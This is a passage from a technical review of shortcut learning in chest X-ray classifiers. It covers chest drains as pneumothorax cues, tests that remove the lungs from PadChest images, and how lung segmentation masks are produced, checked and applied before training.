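*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these models on ChestX-ray14 images, using phrases alone. Five did better when the pneumothorax patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall score adjusted for how common the disease is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but it may have been too poor a detector to show a difference, since its AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR images was only 0.45.

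One of the five was MedCLIP, whose training data included CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Pedersen and colleagues used probes to examine its image network, a ResNet-50 CNN. A probe is a small classifier trained on the output of one layer. Only the probe's weights change during training, so its performance depends on what the layer already represents. The team attached a probe to each of the network's 16 building blocks and one to its final output. They trained all 17 to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, then did the same for pneumothorax and for cardiomegaly on PadChest.

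Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence at each layer as the average distance of the probe's output from 0.5. They took this method from Boland and colleagues, who had found that planted noise affected confidence in a CNN's early layers and planted squares affected it in later ones. This is plausible because early layers respond to fine local texture, while later ones combine small patterns into larger shapes. Pedersen and colleagues therefore expected drains to affect confidence in later layers, and differences between scanners to affect it in early ones.

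The results fit this loosely. On ChestX-ray14, confidence stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for images without it. Among the images without pneumothorax, those with drains scored higher than those without drains. On PadChest, most pneumothorax cases came from one maker's machines, and confidence for pneumothorax jumped at block 3. Cardiomegaly cases were split almost evenly between the two makers, and their curves showed no such pattern.

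This is weak evidence about drains in particular. The probes learned to detect the disease, and confidence rose at block 13 for pneumothorax images with and without drains, so the network may have been recognising the pneumothorax itself. The measure also treats an output of 0.1 as just as confident as 0.9, so higher confidence on images with a drain but no pneumothorax does not show that the drain made the disease seem more likely. The PadChest test set had only four pneumothorax images from the less common maker.

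The final probe's AUROC on ChestX-ray14 was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two are not comparable because Pedersen and colleagues divided images both with and without a pneumothorax by drain status. Every image within a group therefore has the same drain label, so recognising drains does little to raise a model's AUROC there, even if the model otherwise relies on them heavily.

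The drain labels for the images without a pneumothorax are also doubtful. They came from an automatic detector trained only on pneumothorax images. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images and found that three labelled as drain-free contained a drain. The detector may also have labelled drains where there were none, because it marked them in 46% of these images, compared with the 13% that Rueckel and colleagues counted in Munich.

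The study by Sourget and colleagues suggests that training with text offers little protection against shortcuts. It is more informative on this question because its models had no further training on disease labels.

### Encoding a drain and depending on it

A model encodes a drain if its internal features contain enough information to tell whether one is present. Its diagnosis depends on the drain if removing the drain would change the output. Sourget and colleagues make the same distinction for age, sex and race. They caution that although simple classifiers could recover these from the models' features, this does not show that the models use them as shortcuts.

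Pneumothorax models probably encode the presence of drains, because drains are easy to recognise. Graf and colleagues trained a CNN to detect them and reached an AUROC of 0.977 for standard tubes and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, which are thinner and have a curled end. No pneumothorax model in this section scores as high on cases without a drain. If Hermann and colleagues are right, a model can rely on a cue this easy to detect over a more reliable but fainter one.

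A model's dependence on drains can vary even when its image encoding stays the same. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) froze RAD-DINO, an image encoder for chest X-rays, and trained only a final linear layer to detect pneumothorax on CheXpert images. They trained one version on data where every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, and another on data where drains were equally common in patients with and without pneumothorax.

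They tested both versions on four groups of 25 patients, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% after training on the linked data and 56.0% after training on the balanced data. The encoder supplied the same information about drains in both cases, so the difference must come from how the final layer used it. Even the balanced version was only slightly better than chance on its worst group, which suggests that drains were not the model's only problem.

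A model can also encode information about the disease but make little use of it. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) raised a CNN's AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where relying on drains gives the wrong diagnosis, just by rescaling its outputs separately for patients with and without drains.

The evidence that classifiers depend on devices varies in strength. Heat maps in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) highlight the drain in ChestX-ray14 images, which indicates that the drain affects the diagnosis but not by how much. Comparing treated and untreated patients measures the size of the effect, but the groups may differ in other ways. The most direct test is to change one thing in an image and leave the rest alone. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) edited out the pneumothorax but kept the drain, and the classifier still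 predicted a pneumothorax.

### Why a lung mask leaves the drain in place

A drain is harder to mask than a marker in the corner because much of the tube often appears to lie across the lung. The drain enters through the chest wall and ends in the pleural space, which wraps around the lung, and an X-ray flattens these layers into a single plane. When Fel and colleagues had a language model describe features inside RAD-DINO, it described several as a drain crossing the lung or the middle of the chest. ECG wires lie on the skin but can overlap the lungs in the image for the same reason.

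Graf and colleagues did not mask their images, but they gave one model only four patches, taken from the top and bottom of each lung. Its AUROC was still higher with tubes (0.946) than without (0.878). Another model, given a rectangle cropped around both lungs, scored 0.941 both with and without tubes. Cropping probably doesn't explain the equal scores, because the tube remains visible inside the rectangle. The training data may have helped, but with only 39 cases without a tube, the equal scores could also be partly luck.

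Developers could blank the drain as well, but this would hide the lung tissue behind it, and possibly the thin line that reveals the pneumothorax. It would also leave a tube-shaped gap, which a network could learn to recognise instead.

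## Can a model diagnose a chest X-ray from which the lungs have been removed?

Researchers can also use blanking as a test, by hiding only the lungs. A model that still detects pneumonia must be using information from elsewhere in the image. This test requires only a map of the lungs, whereas comparing patients with and without drains requires someone to guess the shortcut beforehand and label thousands of images for it. But the area outside the lungs contains more than shortcuts, so a good score on these images has several possible explanations.

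### Black squares on COVID-19 images

Maguolo and Nanni used an early form of the test in April 2020, when they showed that AlexNet, an early CNN, could recognise an image's source with the centre blacked out. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels. Their largest black square was 300 pixels wide, enough to cover about 69% of a square image.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the squares over the lungs and trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from others. They took the negative test images from a dataset not used in training. The AUROC was 0.68 with negatives from ChestX-ray14, 0.62 with negatives from CheXpert, and 0.36–0.42 with a collection of children's X-rays. The cues around the lungs therefore helped little when the negatives came from a new source. The AUROC for the children's X-rays was below chance, probably because they looked unlike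 the negatives in the training data.

A black square might also disrupt a network regardless of what it covers. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) cites a later experiment on COVID-19 classifiers that controlled for this by comparing a black box over the lungs with one in a random place. One classifier, a DenseNet-121 (a widely used CNN) first trained on everyday photographs, had an AUROC of 0.92 with the random box and still 0.88 with the lungs covered. Another DenseNet-121 was first trained on chest X-rays, including more than 3,000 images of COVID-19, and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.61.

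The second classifier also did better on three external datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against 0.62. Of the six classifiers tested, the four that kept an AUROC above 0.75 without the lungs averaged 0.54–0.65 externally, and the other two averaged 0.73 and 0.79. This suggests that the test can indicate poor external performance, but six is a small sample. The two that did well externally had also been trained on other chest X-rays first, which could have helped them whether or not they used shortcuts.

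### Five versions of every PadChest image

Sourget, who also led the comparison of CLIP models, investigated whether the problem extended beyond COVID-19 and its hastily assembled datasets. The team chose PadChest because researchers had studied it less than CheXpert or ChestX-ray14. They dropped side views and images with unusable labels or no reliable lung mask, leaving 93,203 images. They then made five versions of each image.

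| Version | What remains visible |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole image |
| Lungs removed by outline | Everything outside the lung mask, including the heart |
| Lungs removed by box | Everything outside a rectangle around both lungs |
| Lungs only, by outline | The lungs on a black background |
| Lungs only, by box | The rectangle, including the heart between the lungs |

Sourget and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 models on each version of the images to detect cardiomegaly, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion. They repeated the training five times on different portions of the data and averaged the results. They tested every model on all five versions of the test images.

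If a network trained on images without lungs does well on new images without lungs, the remaining pixels contain information about the label. But that result doesn't show whether a network with access to the lungs uses this information. To test that, one has to train it on full images and then test it on images with the lungs removed.

The remaining pixels contained a lot of information. When a model was trained and tested on the same version of the images, the AUROC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. With the lungs removed by box, the lowest AUROC for any of the five findings was 0.74, for pneumonia. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, a network therefore scored the patient with pneumonia higher about three times in four, using images that showed neither the lungs nor most of the heart.

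A model could not get these scores by always answering "yes", because a model that gives every image the same output has an AUROC of 0.5. Such a model can still have an accuracy above 50%. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer written questions about an X-ray. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything and was still right on 60% of the questions about whether a finding was present, because most of the findings were.

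Removing the relevant region can bring a model close to guessing, so the method does not guarantee high scores. Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. With the disc removed, the AUROC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, against 0.68 for full images. The dataset has only 1,345 images.

### What a model trained on full images does without the lungs

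For all five findings, the models trained on full PadChest images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the models' AUROC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was close to 0.5 or below it. The AUROC rose considerably when the images showed the whole rectangle around the lungs.

Part of the difference may come from how unlike the training images the masked images were, so it doesn't by itself show that the models ignored the lungs. A network trained on whole X-rays has had no training on lungs against a black background. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal features for each full image with those for its masked versions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. The average was 0.90 with the lungs removed by outline, 0.89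 with only the lungs kept by box, 0.83 with the lungs removed by box, and 0.76 with only the lungs kept by outline, which was also the version on which the models failed.

Sourget and colleagues caution against reading much into such similarities, since two images that share more pixels will tend to have more similar features. This also makes the comparison between the two kinds of masking unfair. A model's success without the lungs is stronger evidence than its failure on the lungs alone, which the unfamiliar input can explain. Unfamiliarity is a much less convincing explanation for the success, because a strange input should normally make the ranking worse.

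The team also widened the masks gradually. On images showing only the lungs, the models did nearly as well as on full images once the dilation factor reached 50. On images without the lungs, performance for most findings dropped most steeply at a factor of 100 or more, when most of the image was already black. In the team's example, a factor of 300 covered the entire image. The AUROC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until the image was completely covered.

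Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie close to the lungs, with some at the edge of the image. The finding about the area close to the lungs is ambiguous, because this area can contain shortcuts, such as wires and the outer part of a drain, but also contains the heart and the pleural space. Widening the mask also moves its artificial edge away from the lungs, and an edge close to the lungs could interfere with the patterns a CNN detects.

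### Pacemakers and image edges in the attribution maps

Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to see which parts of the images mattered. SHAP divides an image into patches, covers different combinations of them, and estimates each patch's contribution from the changes in the model's output. They allowed 1,000 model evaluations per image.

In one image of a patient with a pacemaker, the SHAP map for cardiomegaly highlighted the device. The maps also highlighted the heart, so the model had not simply replaced the disease with the shortcut. A pacemaker is not a sign of an enlarged heart, but the two often occur in the same patients, so a doctor can easily see why a model might have associated them. When the lungs were missing, the maps highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. SHAP could also miss a diffuse cue, such as a scanner's noise, because covering one patch leaves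 the same noise in all the others.

Such maps can reveal a suspicious cue in an individual image, but a map centred on the chest is not a sign that the diagnosis is sound. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used another method, Grad-CAM, to measure how strongly attribution concentrated on the chest in a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. The chest typically received about 1.6 times its fair share of attribution, whether the model's positive finding was right or wrong. This concentration distinguished right from wrong findings no better than chance at the training hospital and at Stanford, and somewhat better than chance at two hospitals in Hanoi (AUROC 0.62).

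### The same images in front of a radiology resident

A model might also do well without the lungs because genuine signs of disease remain visible. To check this, Sourget and colleagues showed 75 test images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. For each combination of finding and version, they chose one image with a high predicted probability, one near the middle and one with a low probability.

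The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five findings, since one patient can have several. The resident found two, both in images with the lungs removed by outline. One was cardiomegaly, which was visible because the heart remained in the image.

This makes it unlikely that the models were mainly using signs that doctors look for, but the study was small and had only one reader. The resident had practised on only ten images, while the models had trained on tens of thousands. The resident also had to name the findings, whereas AUROC only measures how well a model ranks patients, so the resident's 2 out of 35 can't be compared directly with the models' 0.74. Even the full images were difficult, partly because the resident wasn't told the projection. The resident commented on one image that the diagnosis would depend heavily on whether it was AP or PA.

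### The external test on ChestX-ray14

If the models relied on shortcuts specific to PadChest, they should do worse on another hospital's images, and those trained on images without lungs should do worst. Sourget and colleagues tested this on 22,004 images from ChestX-ray14. The table shows the average AUROC for each training version.

| Training version | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
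|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Lungs only, by box | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Lungs only, by outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lungs removed by outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Lungs removed by box | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The models trained without lungs were mostly close to guessing, as expected. But the models trained on the lungs alone did little better, and training on full images gave the best scores for cardiomegaly, effusion and pneumonia. Pneumothorax was the only condition for which training on the lungs alone, cropped to their outline, gave the best result, 0.60 against 0.56. The difference was statistically significant, but neither score is good, and PadChest has very few pneumothorax cases to learn from.

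These figures are weak evidence of whether masking helps at a new hospital, because every model was tested on full images. A model trained on lungs against a black background had no training on the ribs, shoulders, text and tubes in those images. In practice, a developer who trained on masked images would also mask the new hospital's images. The models trained without lungs were also tested on unfamiliar input. Their low scores may be due to that, or to PadChest's background cues not carrying over to ChestX-ray14. A cleaner test would remove the lungs from the external images as well.

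### Disease that remains outside the lung mask

Some of the diagnostic information outside the lungs is legitimate. For example, removing the lungs by outline leaves the heart in place, so a high score for cardiomegaly on those images is not evidence of a shortcut.

Effusions are a less obvious case, but the fluid lies around the lung and may fall outside the mask. Chapagai and colleagues drew their chest region with such problems in mind. They began with masks from HybridGNet, the segmentation network that also produced the PadChest masks. They joined the lungs and heart into one shape, extended it into the costophrenic recesses (the pockets between the diaphragm and the ribs where fluid settles), and added a margin.

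Disease inside the lung can also remain in the image after masking. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) notes that COVID-19 can cause dense patches at the edge of the lung, which hide its boundary with the chest wall. If a segmentation network leaves such a patch out of the lung mask, removing the masked area does not remove the disease.

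Removing a rectangular box instead of the lung outline reduces much of this problem, because the box also covers most of the heart and the tissue between the lungs. Widening the mask reduces it further. The scores of 0.74 or more with the box are therefore stronger evidence than the scores with the outline, although fluid or diseased lung could still lie outside the box if the mask missed part of the lung.

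A more precise version of the test would hide only the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area a radiologist had marked for the finding and, separately, an area of the same size elsewhere. If hiding the marked area changes a model's answer no more often than hiding the other area, the answer probably doesn't depend on the marked area. Radiologists have to mark the images for this test, so it is much more expensive than using an automatic lung mask.

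### The shape of the hole

Cutting the lungs out along their outline leaves a black area whose shape can reveal the disease. A collapsed lobe makes a lung smaller, an effusion cuts off its base, and an enlarged heart pushes into the lung beside it. A network could learn to diagnose all three from the silhouette alone. This wouldn't necessarily be a shortcut, because the shape can be a real sign of the disease.

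Sourget and colleagues used the boxes partly to remove this information. A box hides the curves of the lungs but still reveals their overall height and width, and their experiments on retinal images showed that a network can exploit the size of a mask. Maguolo and Nanni's squares avoided this problem because they were the same size in every image, although a fixed square covers more of the lungs in some patients than in others.

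A direct control would be to train a network on the masks alone, as white shapes on black. If it did as well as the network trained on images without lungs, the shape would be enough to explain the result. If it did much worse, the surrounding pixels must also contain information that the other network uses.

### Age, sex, projection and scanner

The parts of the image outside the lungs also contain information about the patient and how the X-ray was taken. Bones change with age, breast tissue differs between the sexes, and the position of the shoulders can indicate the projection. All of these predict disease to some extent, although they are not signs of it. A model that uses them differs from one that reads a printed letter, because correlations such as the one between age and heart disease hold in most hospitals.

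To test how well such information alone predicts a diagnosis, Sourget and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which add up a weighted score, on each patient's year of birth, sex and projection. Without any pixels, the AUROC was 0.77 for cardiomegaly, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. The AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia from images without lungs seems less remarkable when compared with 0.60 than with 0.5, the value for random guessing. Still, the image models beat this baseline for every finding, so these three variables, at least in a simple weighted sum, do not explain the whole result.

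The baseline leaves out other information in the image, including which scanner took it. In the very similar selection of PadChest images that Pedersen and colleagues used, about 90% of the pneumothorax images but only half of the others came from Philips machines. Ranking every Philips image above every image from the other maker would give an AUROC of about 0.70 for pneumothorax, as high as the baseline from age, sex and projection combined, but only 0.51 for cardiomegaly. The scanner could explain much of the pneumothorax result, but it can explain the results for other conditions only if their images are similarly unbalanced between makers.

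Adding the scanner to the baseline would be an easy improvement. A stricter control is to compare only patients who are alike in these respects. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for projection. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label, and separately with one that had the same label, to test whether the models' answers followed the new image's label. A score of 0 means no relation, and 100 means the answers always follow the label. The four models that used the image scored 23–42, and 16–34 when the replacements had the same projection as the originals. The models were therefore responding to more than the projection, though it may have contributed to the higher scores.

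The same approach would work for images without lungs. For example, testing the pneumothorax models only on images from Philips machines would remove the difference between the two makers. If the AUROC stayed well above 0.5, the models would have to be using something other than the machine's maker.

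## How are the lungs located and the rest of the image removed?

Sourget and colleagues used masks to hide the lungs, but developers also use such masks to hide everything else, as a remedy for shortcut learning. A segmentation network first predicts which pixels belong to the lungs. The developers discard masks that seem unreliable, widen the rest by a fixed margin, and then either blank the pixels outside the mask or crop the image to a rectangle around it. They train the classifier on the resulting images. A hospital that uses the classifier must process its own images in the same way, so it needs a good mask for every patient.

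### Predicting the outline

Most segmentation networks are versions of the U-Net, a CNN that compresses an image and then expands it back to full size, giving each pixel a probability of belonging to the lungs. The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted mask A with a human-drawn mask B:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of pixels in the two masks, and |A ∩ B| is the number they share. A Dice score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means a perfect match.

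Networks score highly on benchmark images. Andrabi and Bhat (2026), in *Enhancing the Generalizability of Deep Learning–Based Models for Lung Field Segmentation*, reached a Dice of 0.98 on JSRT, a Japanese set of 247 X-rays, though they warn that accuracy often drops on images from other equipment or patients. A mask can also have a high Dice despite a serious error. Suppose the lungs cover 10,000 pixels, and the mask covers 9,000 of them and nothing else. The Dice is 2 × 9,000/(10,000 + 9,000), or 0.95, but the mask has cut off a tenth of the lungs, which might contain the disease.

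A U-Net classifies pixels without constraining the overall shape, so its lung mask may have holes or stray islands. *Improving anatomical plausibility in medical image segmentation via hybrid graph neural networks* (Gaggion, Mansilla and colleagues, 2022) presents HybridGNet, which is designed to avoid this. It predicts the positions of a fixed set of points, with 44 on the outline of the right lung, 50 on the left lung and 26 on the heart. A CNN first compresses the image into a short list of numbers. A graph network, which links each point to its neighbours along the outline, then turns these numbers into coordinates, using extra image detail from around each point. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted points and the annotated ones. The predicted outlines are then filled in to produce the masks.

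On JSRT, HybridGNet's Dice for the lungs was 0.974, slightly below a U-Net's 0.981. But the largest distance between the predicted and true outlines averaged 12 mm, against 22 mm for the U-Net, because a stray island in the predicted mask barely affects the Dice but lies far from the true outline. nnU-Net, a self-configuring U-Net, beat both networks on both measures. When the team covered parts of the images with black boxes, HybridGNet's accuracy fell more slowly than either U-Net's as the boxes grew. This is useful on hospital images, where pacemakers, cables and privacy boxes often cover part of the chest. HybridGNet did much worse on patients under 18, who were rare in its training data.

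### The CheXmask collection

Researchers who use the large public datasets rarely have to segment the images themselves. *CheXmask* (Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) provides lung and heart masks for 657,566 frontal images from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR. HybridGNet, trained on 911 annotated X-rays, produced the masks.

Two physicians checked 50 images from each dataset. The average Dice score for the lungs ranged from 0.95 on CheXpert to 0.98 on VinDr-CXR, about as high as the physicians' agreement with each other. They corrected HybridGNet's outlines instead of drawing their own, which probably raised the scores. The largest errors were in the heart and at the bottom of the lungs, where effusions often collect. The physicians also found the boundaries blurriest in these areas.

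### Checking a mask without a human outline

Nobody has outlined the lungs by hand in most of these images, so the true Dice is unknown. CheXmask estimates it for each mask using reverse classification accuracy (RCA), which Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues proposed in *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017). They treat the predicted mask as if it were correct and build a second segmentation model from that single image and its mask. They then run the second model on reference images that experts have already outlined, and calculate its Dice there. The second model should do well on at least some of the reference images if the original mask is good, but if the mask includes half the abdomen, the model will tend to repeat the mistake and score badly on all of them. They use the best score as their estimate.

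In CheXmask, the second model warps the new X-ray to match each of the five most similar reference images, applies the same warp to the mask, and compares the result with the expert's outline. It averages the five Dice scores to estimate the mask's quality. To test this method, Gaggion and colleagues produced masks of varying quality by stopping the training of 12 U-Nets at different points. The estimated and true Dice scores had a correlation of 0.94, though the estimates tended to be slightly too low. Some of these masks were deliberately poor, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can tell a good mask from a slightly worse one.

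The team recommends using only masks with an estimated Dice above 0.7. Images whose masks scored lower were often unsuitable themselves, and included side views filed as frontal ones and, in PadChest, an X-ray of a mobile phone. The cut-off removes between 1% and 5% of masks in ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and under 1% in CheXpert. Sourget and colleagues applied it and still found a mask that extended outside the chest.

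Estimated mask quality was lower for AP images than for PA images in every dataset that contained both. Patients imaged in bed are harder to position, and cables often cover part of the chest. Discarding poor masks may therefore remove more of the sickest patients and make a test set easier than the hospital's caseload.

One score per image also doesn't show which part of the outline is wrong. *CheXmask-U* (Cosarinsky, Gaggion and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of HybridGNet to draw 50 slightly different outlines for each image. A point's position is less certain the more it varies between outlines. When the team blacked out part of an image, uncertainty was much higher for points under the black square than for those outside it. The average uncertainty also separated images above and below the 0.7 cut-off with an AUROC of 0.98. Developers could use these values to widen a mask only where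 its edge is uncertain, instead of uniformly. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) keeps the original idea but avoids training a new model for each image, and adds statistical guarantees to the estimates.

### Widening the mask and blanking the rest

Dilation adds every pixel within a chosen distance of the mask, and erosion removes every mask pixel within a chosen distance of its edge. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) used both in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*. They adapted MedSAM, a general segmentation model for medical images, to lungs using 292 X-rays. They eroded each mask by 5 pixels to delete small specks, then dilated it by 15 pixels for a tight mask or 50 for a loose one. Because of the erosion, the net widening is about 10 or 45 pixels. The wider margin preserves the outline of the heart and the tissue around the hilum, where the airways and large blood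 vessels enter the lung.

The width of a mask's margin in pixels depends on the size of the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) dilated CheXmask's masks by 60 pixels at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024. The classifier took images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the margin shrank to about 13 pixels. On JSRT images, where each pixel at the larger size covers 0.35 mm, 60 pixels would be 2.1 cm. That is enough to recover a lung edge that the segmentation network misplaced slightly, but it also restores any wire or tubing within 2 cm of the lung.

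The blanking itself is a simple calculation for each pixel:

new image = M × I + (1 − M) × c

Here, I is the original brightness, M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and c is a fill value. A pixel inside the mask keeps its brightness because the second term is zero, and a pixel outside becomes c because the first term is zero. Setting c to 0 makes the background black.

To crop an image, developers find the smallest rectangle that contains the whole mask, cut the image to that rectangle, and resize it for the classifier. Small errors in the outline matter less here, because only the outermost points of the mask affect the rectangle. But a stray patch of the mask far from the lungs can enlarge the rectangle considerably, which is a reason to prefer a network that always draws each lung in one piece.

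### When disease hides the edge of the lung

Segmentation networks find the lungs largely by the contrast between dark air and paler tissue, which fluid and dense pneumonia can erase. *Deep Learning-based Four-region Lung Segmentation in Chest Radiography for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2020) reports that severe pneumonia at the base of the lungs hid their border with the diaphragm and heart, making the masks too small. Images masked this way would be missing part of the disease a classifier trained on them is supposed to detect.

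Whether a lung mask includes diseased areas depends partly on what the annotators were asked to draw. Some outline only the air-filled part of the lung, which excludes diseased areas by design. Others outline the whole lung as it would normally appear. According to Gaggion and colleagues, CheXmask's masks are closer to whole-lung outlines, because HybridGNet tends to produce plausible lung shapes even when disease obscures the lung's edge.

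*CF-Seg*, a paper by Mehta, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues for the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2025, found that this doesn't fully protect them. Doctors outlined the lungs in 100 images with a pleural effusion and 40 healthy ones, taken equally from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. Against these outlines, CheXmask's masks had a Dice score above 0.95 for the healthy images but only about 0.87 for those with an effusion, where they tended to be too small. If missing lung were the only error, a Dice score of 0.87 would mean the mask left out about 23% of the lung area.

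The quality filter probably catches few of these cases. About 40% of CheXpert images are labelled positive for effusion, yet fewer than 1% of the dataset's masks fall below the cut-off.

Mehta and colleagues segment a counterfactual image, an edited version of the X-ray that shows how the patient would look without the effusion. They use a generative model to remove the fluid and a U-Net to outline the lungs in the edited image, then apply the resulting mask to the original. In a blind comparison, doctors preferred these masks to CheXmask's for 74% of the effusion images from MIMIC-CXR and 72% of those from PadChest, though only one doctor judged each dataset. For healthy images, the doctors slightly preferred CheXmask's masks.

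Part of this improvement came from the U-Net, whose Dice score on the effusion images was already 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.91 in PadChest without editing. Editing added less than 0.01 in both datasets. It helped more on the images where CheXmask had drawn the lungs too small, raising the Dice score from 0.87 to 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.88 to 0.90 in PadChest. The method needs a generative model that can remove the disease being studied, and the team tested it only on effusions.

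Other researchers fill in the missing lung differently. *Lung Segmentation from Chest X-rays using Variational Data Imputation* (Selvan, Dam and colleagues, 2020) treats the opaque areas as missing data and trains a network to complete the outline. *CheXpercept* (2026), a benchmark for locating disease on X-rays, extends each lung mask to include any diseased area that overlaps it. This works for a benchmark because the disease has already been outlined, but a classifier can't depend on it because it still has to find the disease.

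### The parts of a healthy lung outside the mask

Even a perfect standard outline leaves out much of the lung. The lungs extend behind the heart and below the top of the diaphragm, but annotators usually stop where these pale structures begin. In *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024) used CT scans, which show the chest in three dimensions, to measure how much is missing. They flattened scans of 55 people with healthy lungs into synthetic X-rays and had two radiologists outline the lungs in both versions. On average, the X-ray outlines missed 27.3% of the lung volume. They missed more of the left lung (32.9%), much of which lies behind the heart, than of the right (22.8%).

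A tumour or pneumonia behind the heart or diaphragm can show faintly on the full image, but masking removes it. *AnyCXR* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a segmentation network on synthetic X-rays with masks projected from CT scans. The network outlines 54 structures, including the lobes of the lungs, the ribs and the chambers of the heart, so developers can choose which to keep.

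### Cues that the mask creates

Blanking introduces an edge that was not in the X-ray. The edge is usually sharp, because the brightness jumps from real tissue to a constant value within one pixel, and CNNs detect sharp edges easily. Sutariya and Petersen warn that a network could use such artificial boundaries as shortcuts, and suggest filling the blank area with plausible tissue or using a type of network that ignores missing pixels. Cropping avoids these boundaries because every remaining pixel keeps its original neighbours, except at the border of the image.

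The shape of the mask is harder to hide. Sourget and colleagues demonstrated this with their retinal images. The proportions of the optic disc can indicate glaucoma, but its size alone does not. A network trained on images of only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78. When the team enlarged the masks of only one class, the AUROC rose to 1.0, meaning perfect separation of the classes, at the smallest enlargement they tried and stayed there with larger ones.

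Segmentation errors can have an effect similar to deliberately enlarging the masks of one class, though weaker. In Mehta and colleagues' data, CheXmask's masks of the right lung were smaller on average in patients with an effusion than in healthy patients. Segmenting the edited images reduced this difference by about three-quarters in PadChest and by about half in MIMIC-CXR. A classifier trained with CheXmask's masks could therefore learn that a small mask suggests an effusion. This association comes partly from the disease and partly from the segmentation network's mistakes, so it might change if a hospital used a different network. Dilation doesn't remove it, because a small mask stays smaller than a large one when both grow by the same margin.

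### Choosing what to keep

The region to keep depends on the disease. Detecting cardiomegaly requires the heart, which a mask that follows the lung outline removes, but the dent the heart makes in the left lung remains visible. Pleural effusions and thickening lie at or beyond the edge of the lung. Rib fractures may be visible where the ribs overlap the lungs, but a fractured collarbone or the outer end of a rib can fall outside even a widened mask.

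| Method | What it keeps | What it removes | Cues it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline mask | The visible lung, with any ribs and tubing that cross it | The heart, chest wall and corner text, and sometimes diseased lung | A sharp edge and the exact shape of the mask |
| Dilated mask | The same, plus a band of nearby tissue that includes the heart's outline | The middle of the heart, the shoulders and most text | A sharp edge and a smoother version of the shape |
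| Blanked box | Everything in a rectangle around the lungs, including most of the heart | The corners, the image borders and the outer chest wall | Straight edges and the height and width of the lungs |
| Crop | The same as the blanked box | The same as the blanked box | The lungs' proportions, or distortion if resizing changes them |

Boxes and crops keep the tubing that crosses the lungs, devices over the heart, and any text inside the rectangle.

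Developers can instead draw a region around the whole chest cavity, like the one in which Chapagai and colleagues measured attribution. Their region had a margin of 2.5% of the image size and contained, on average, 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased in each CheXpert finding, 98% in VinDr-CXR and 96% in ChestX-ray14. Used as a mask, it would remove the corners of the image and very little of the diseased area, but it would keep almost everything that lies over the chest.

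## Do models trained on masked or cropped images work better at other hospitals?

To test masking fairly, researchers need to train two models on the same patients, one with masked images and one with full images, and compare them at a second hospital, giving the masked-image model masked images there too. Few studies have done this. *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets* (2023) notes that an earlier study reported better results on ChestX-ray14 after segmenting the lungs but did no external test. Sourget and colleagues tested their models trained on masked images at another hospital, but only on full images. Studies closer to a fair test suggest that cropping makes little difference and that masking can worsen performance.

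### From Boston to Stanford

Sutariya and Petersen trained DenseNet-121 models to detect 11 findings on 34,400 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient. They prepared the images in four ways: unchanged, masked with widened CheXmask outlines, cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, and enhanced by adjusting contrast separately in small tiles. They tested each model on images prepared in the same way as its training images, 1,430 from MIMIC-CXR and 51,627 from CheXpert. They also measured how well each model's features predicted the patient's race. The table shows average AUROCs over five training runs.

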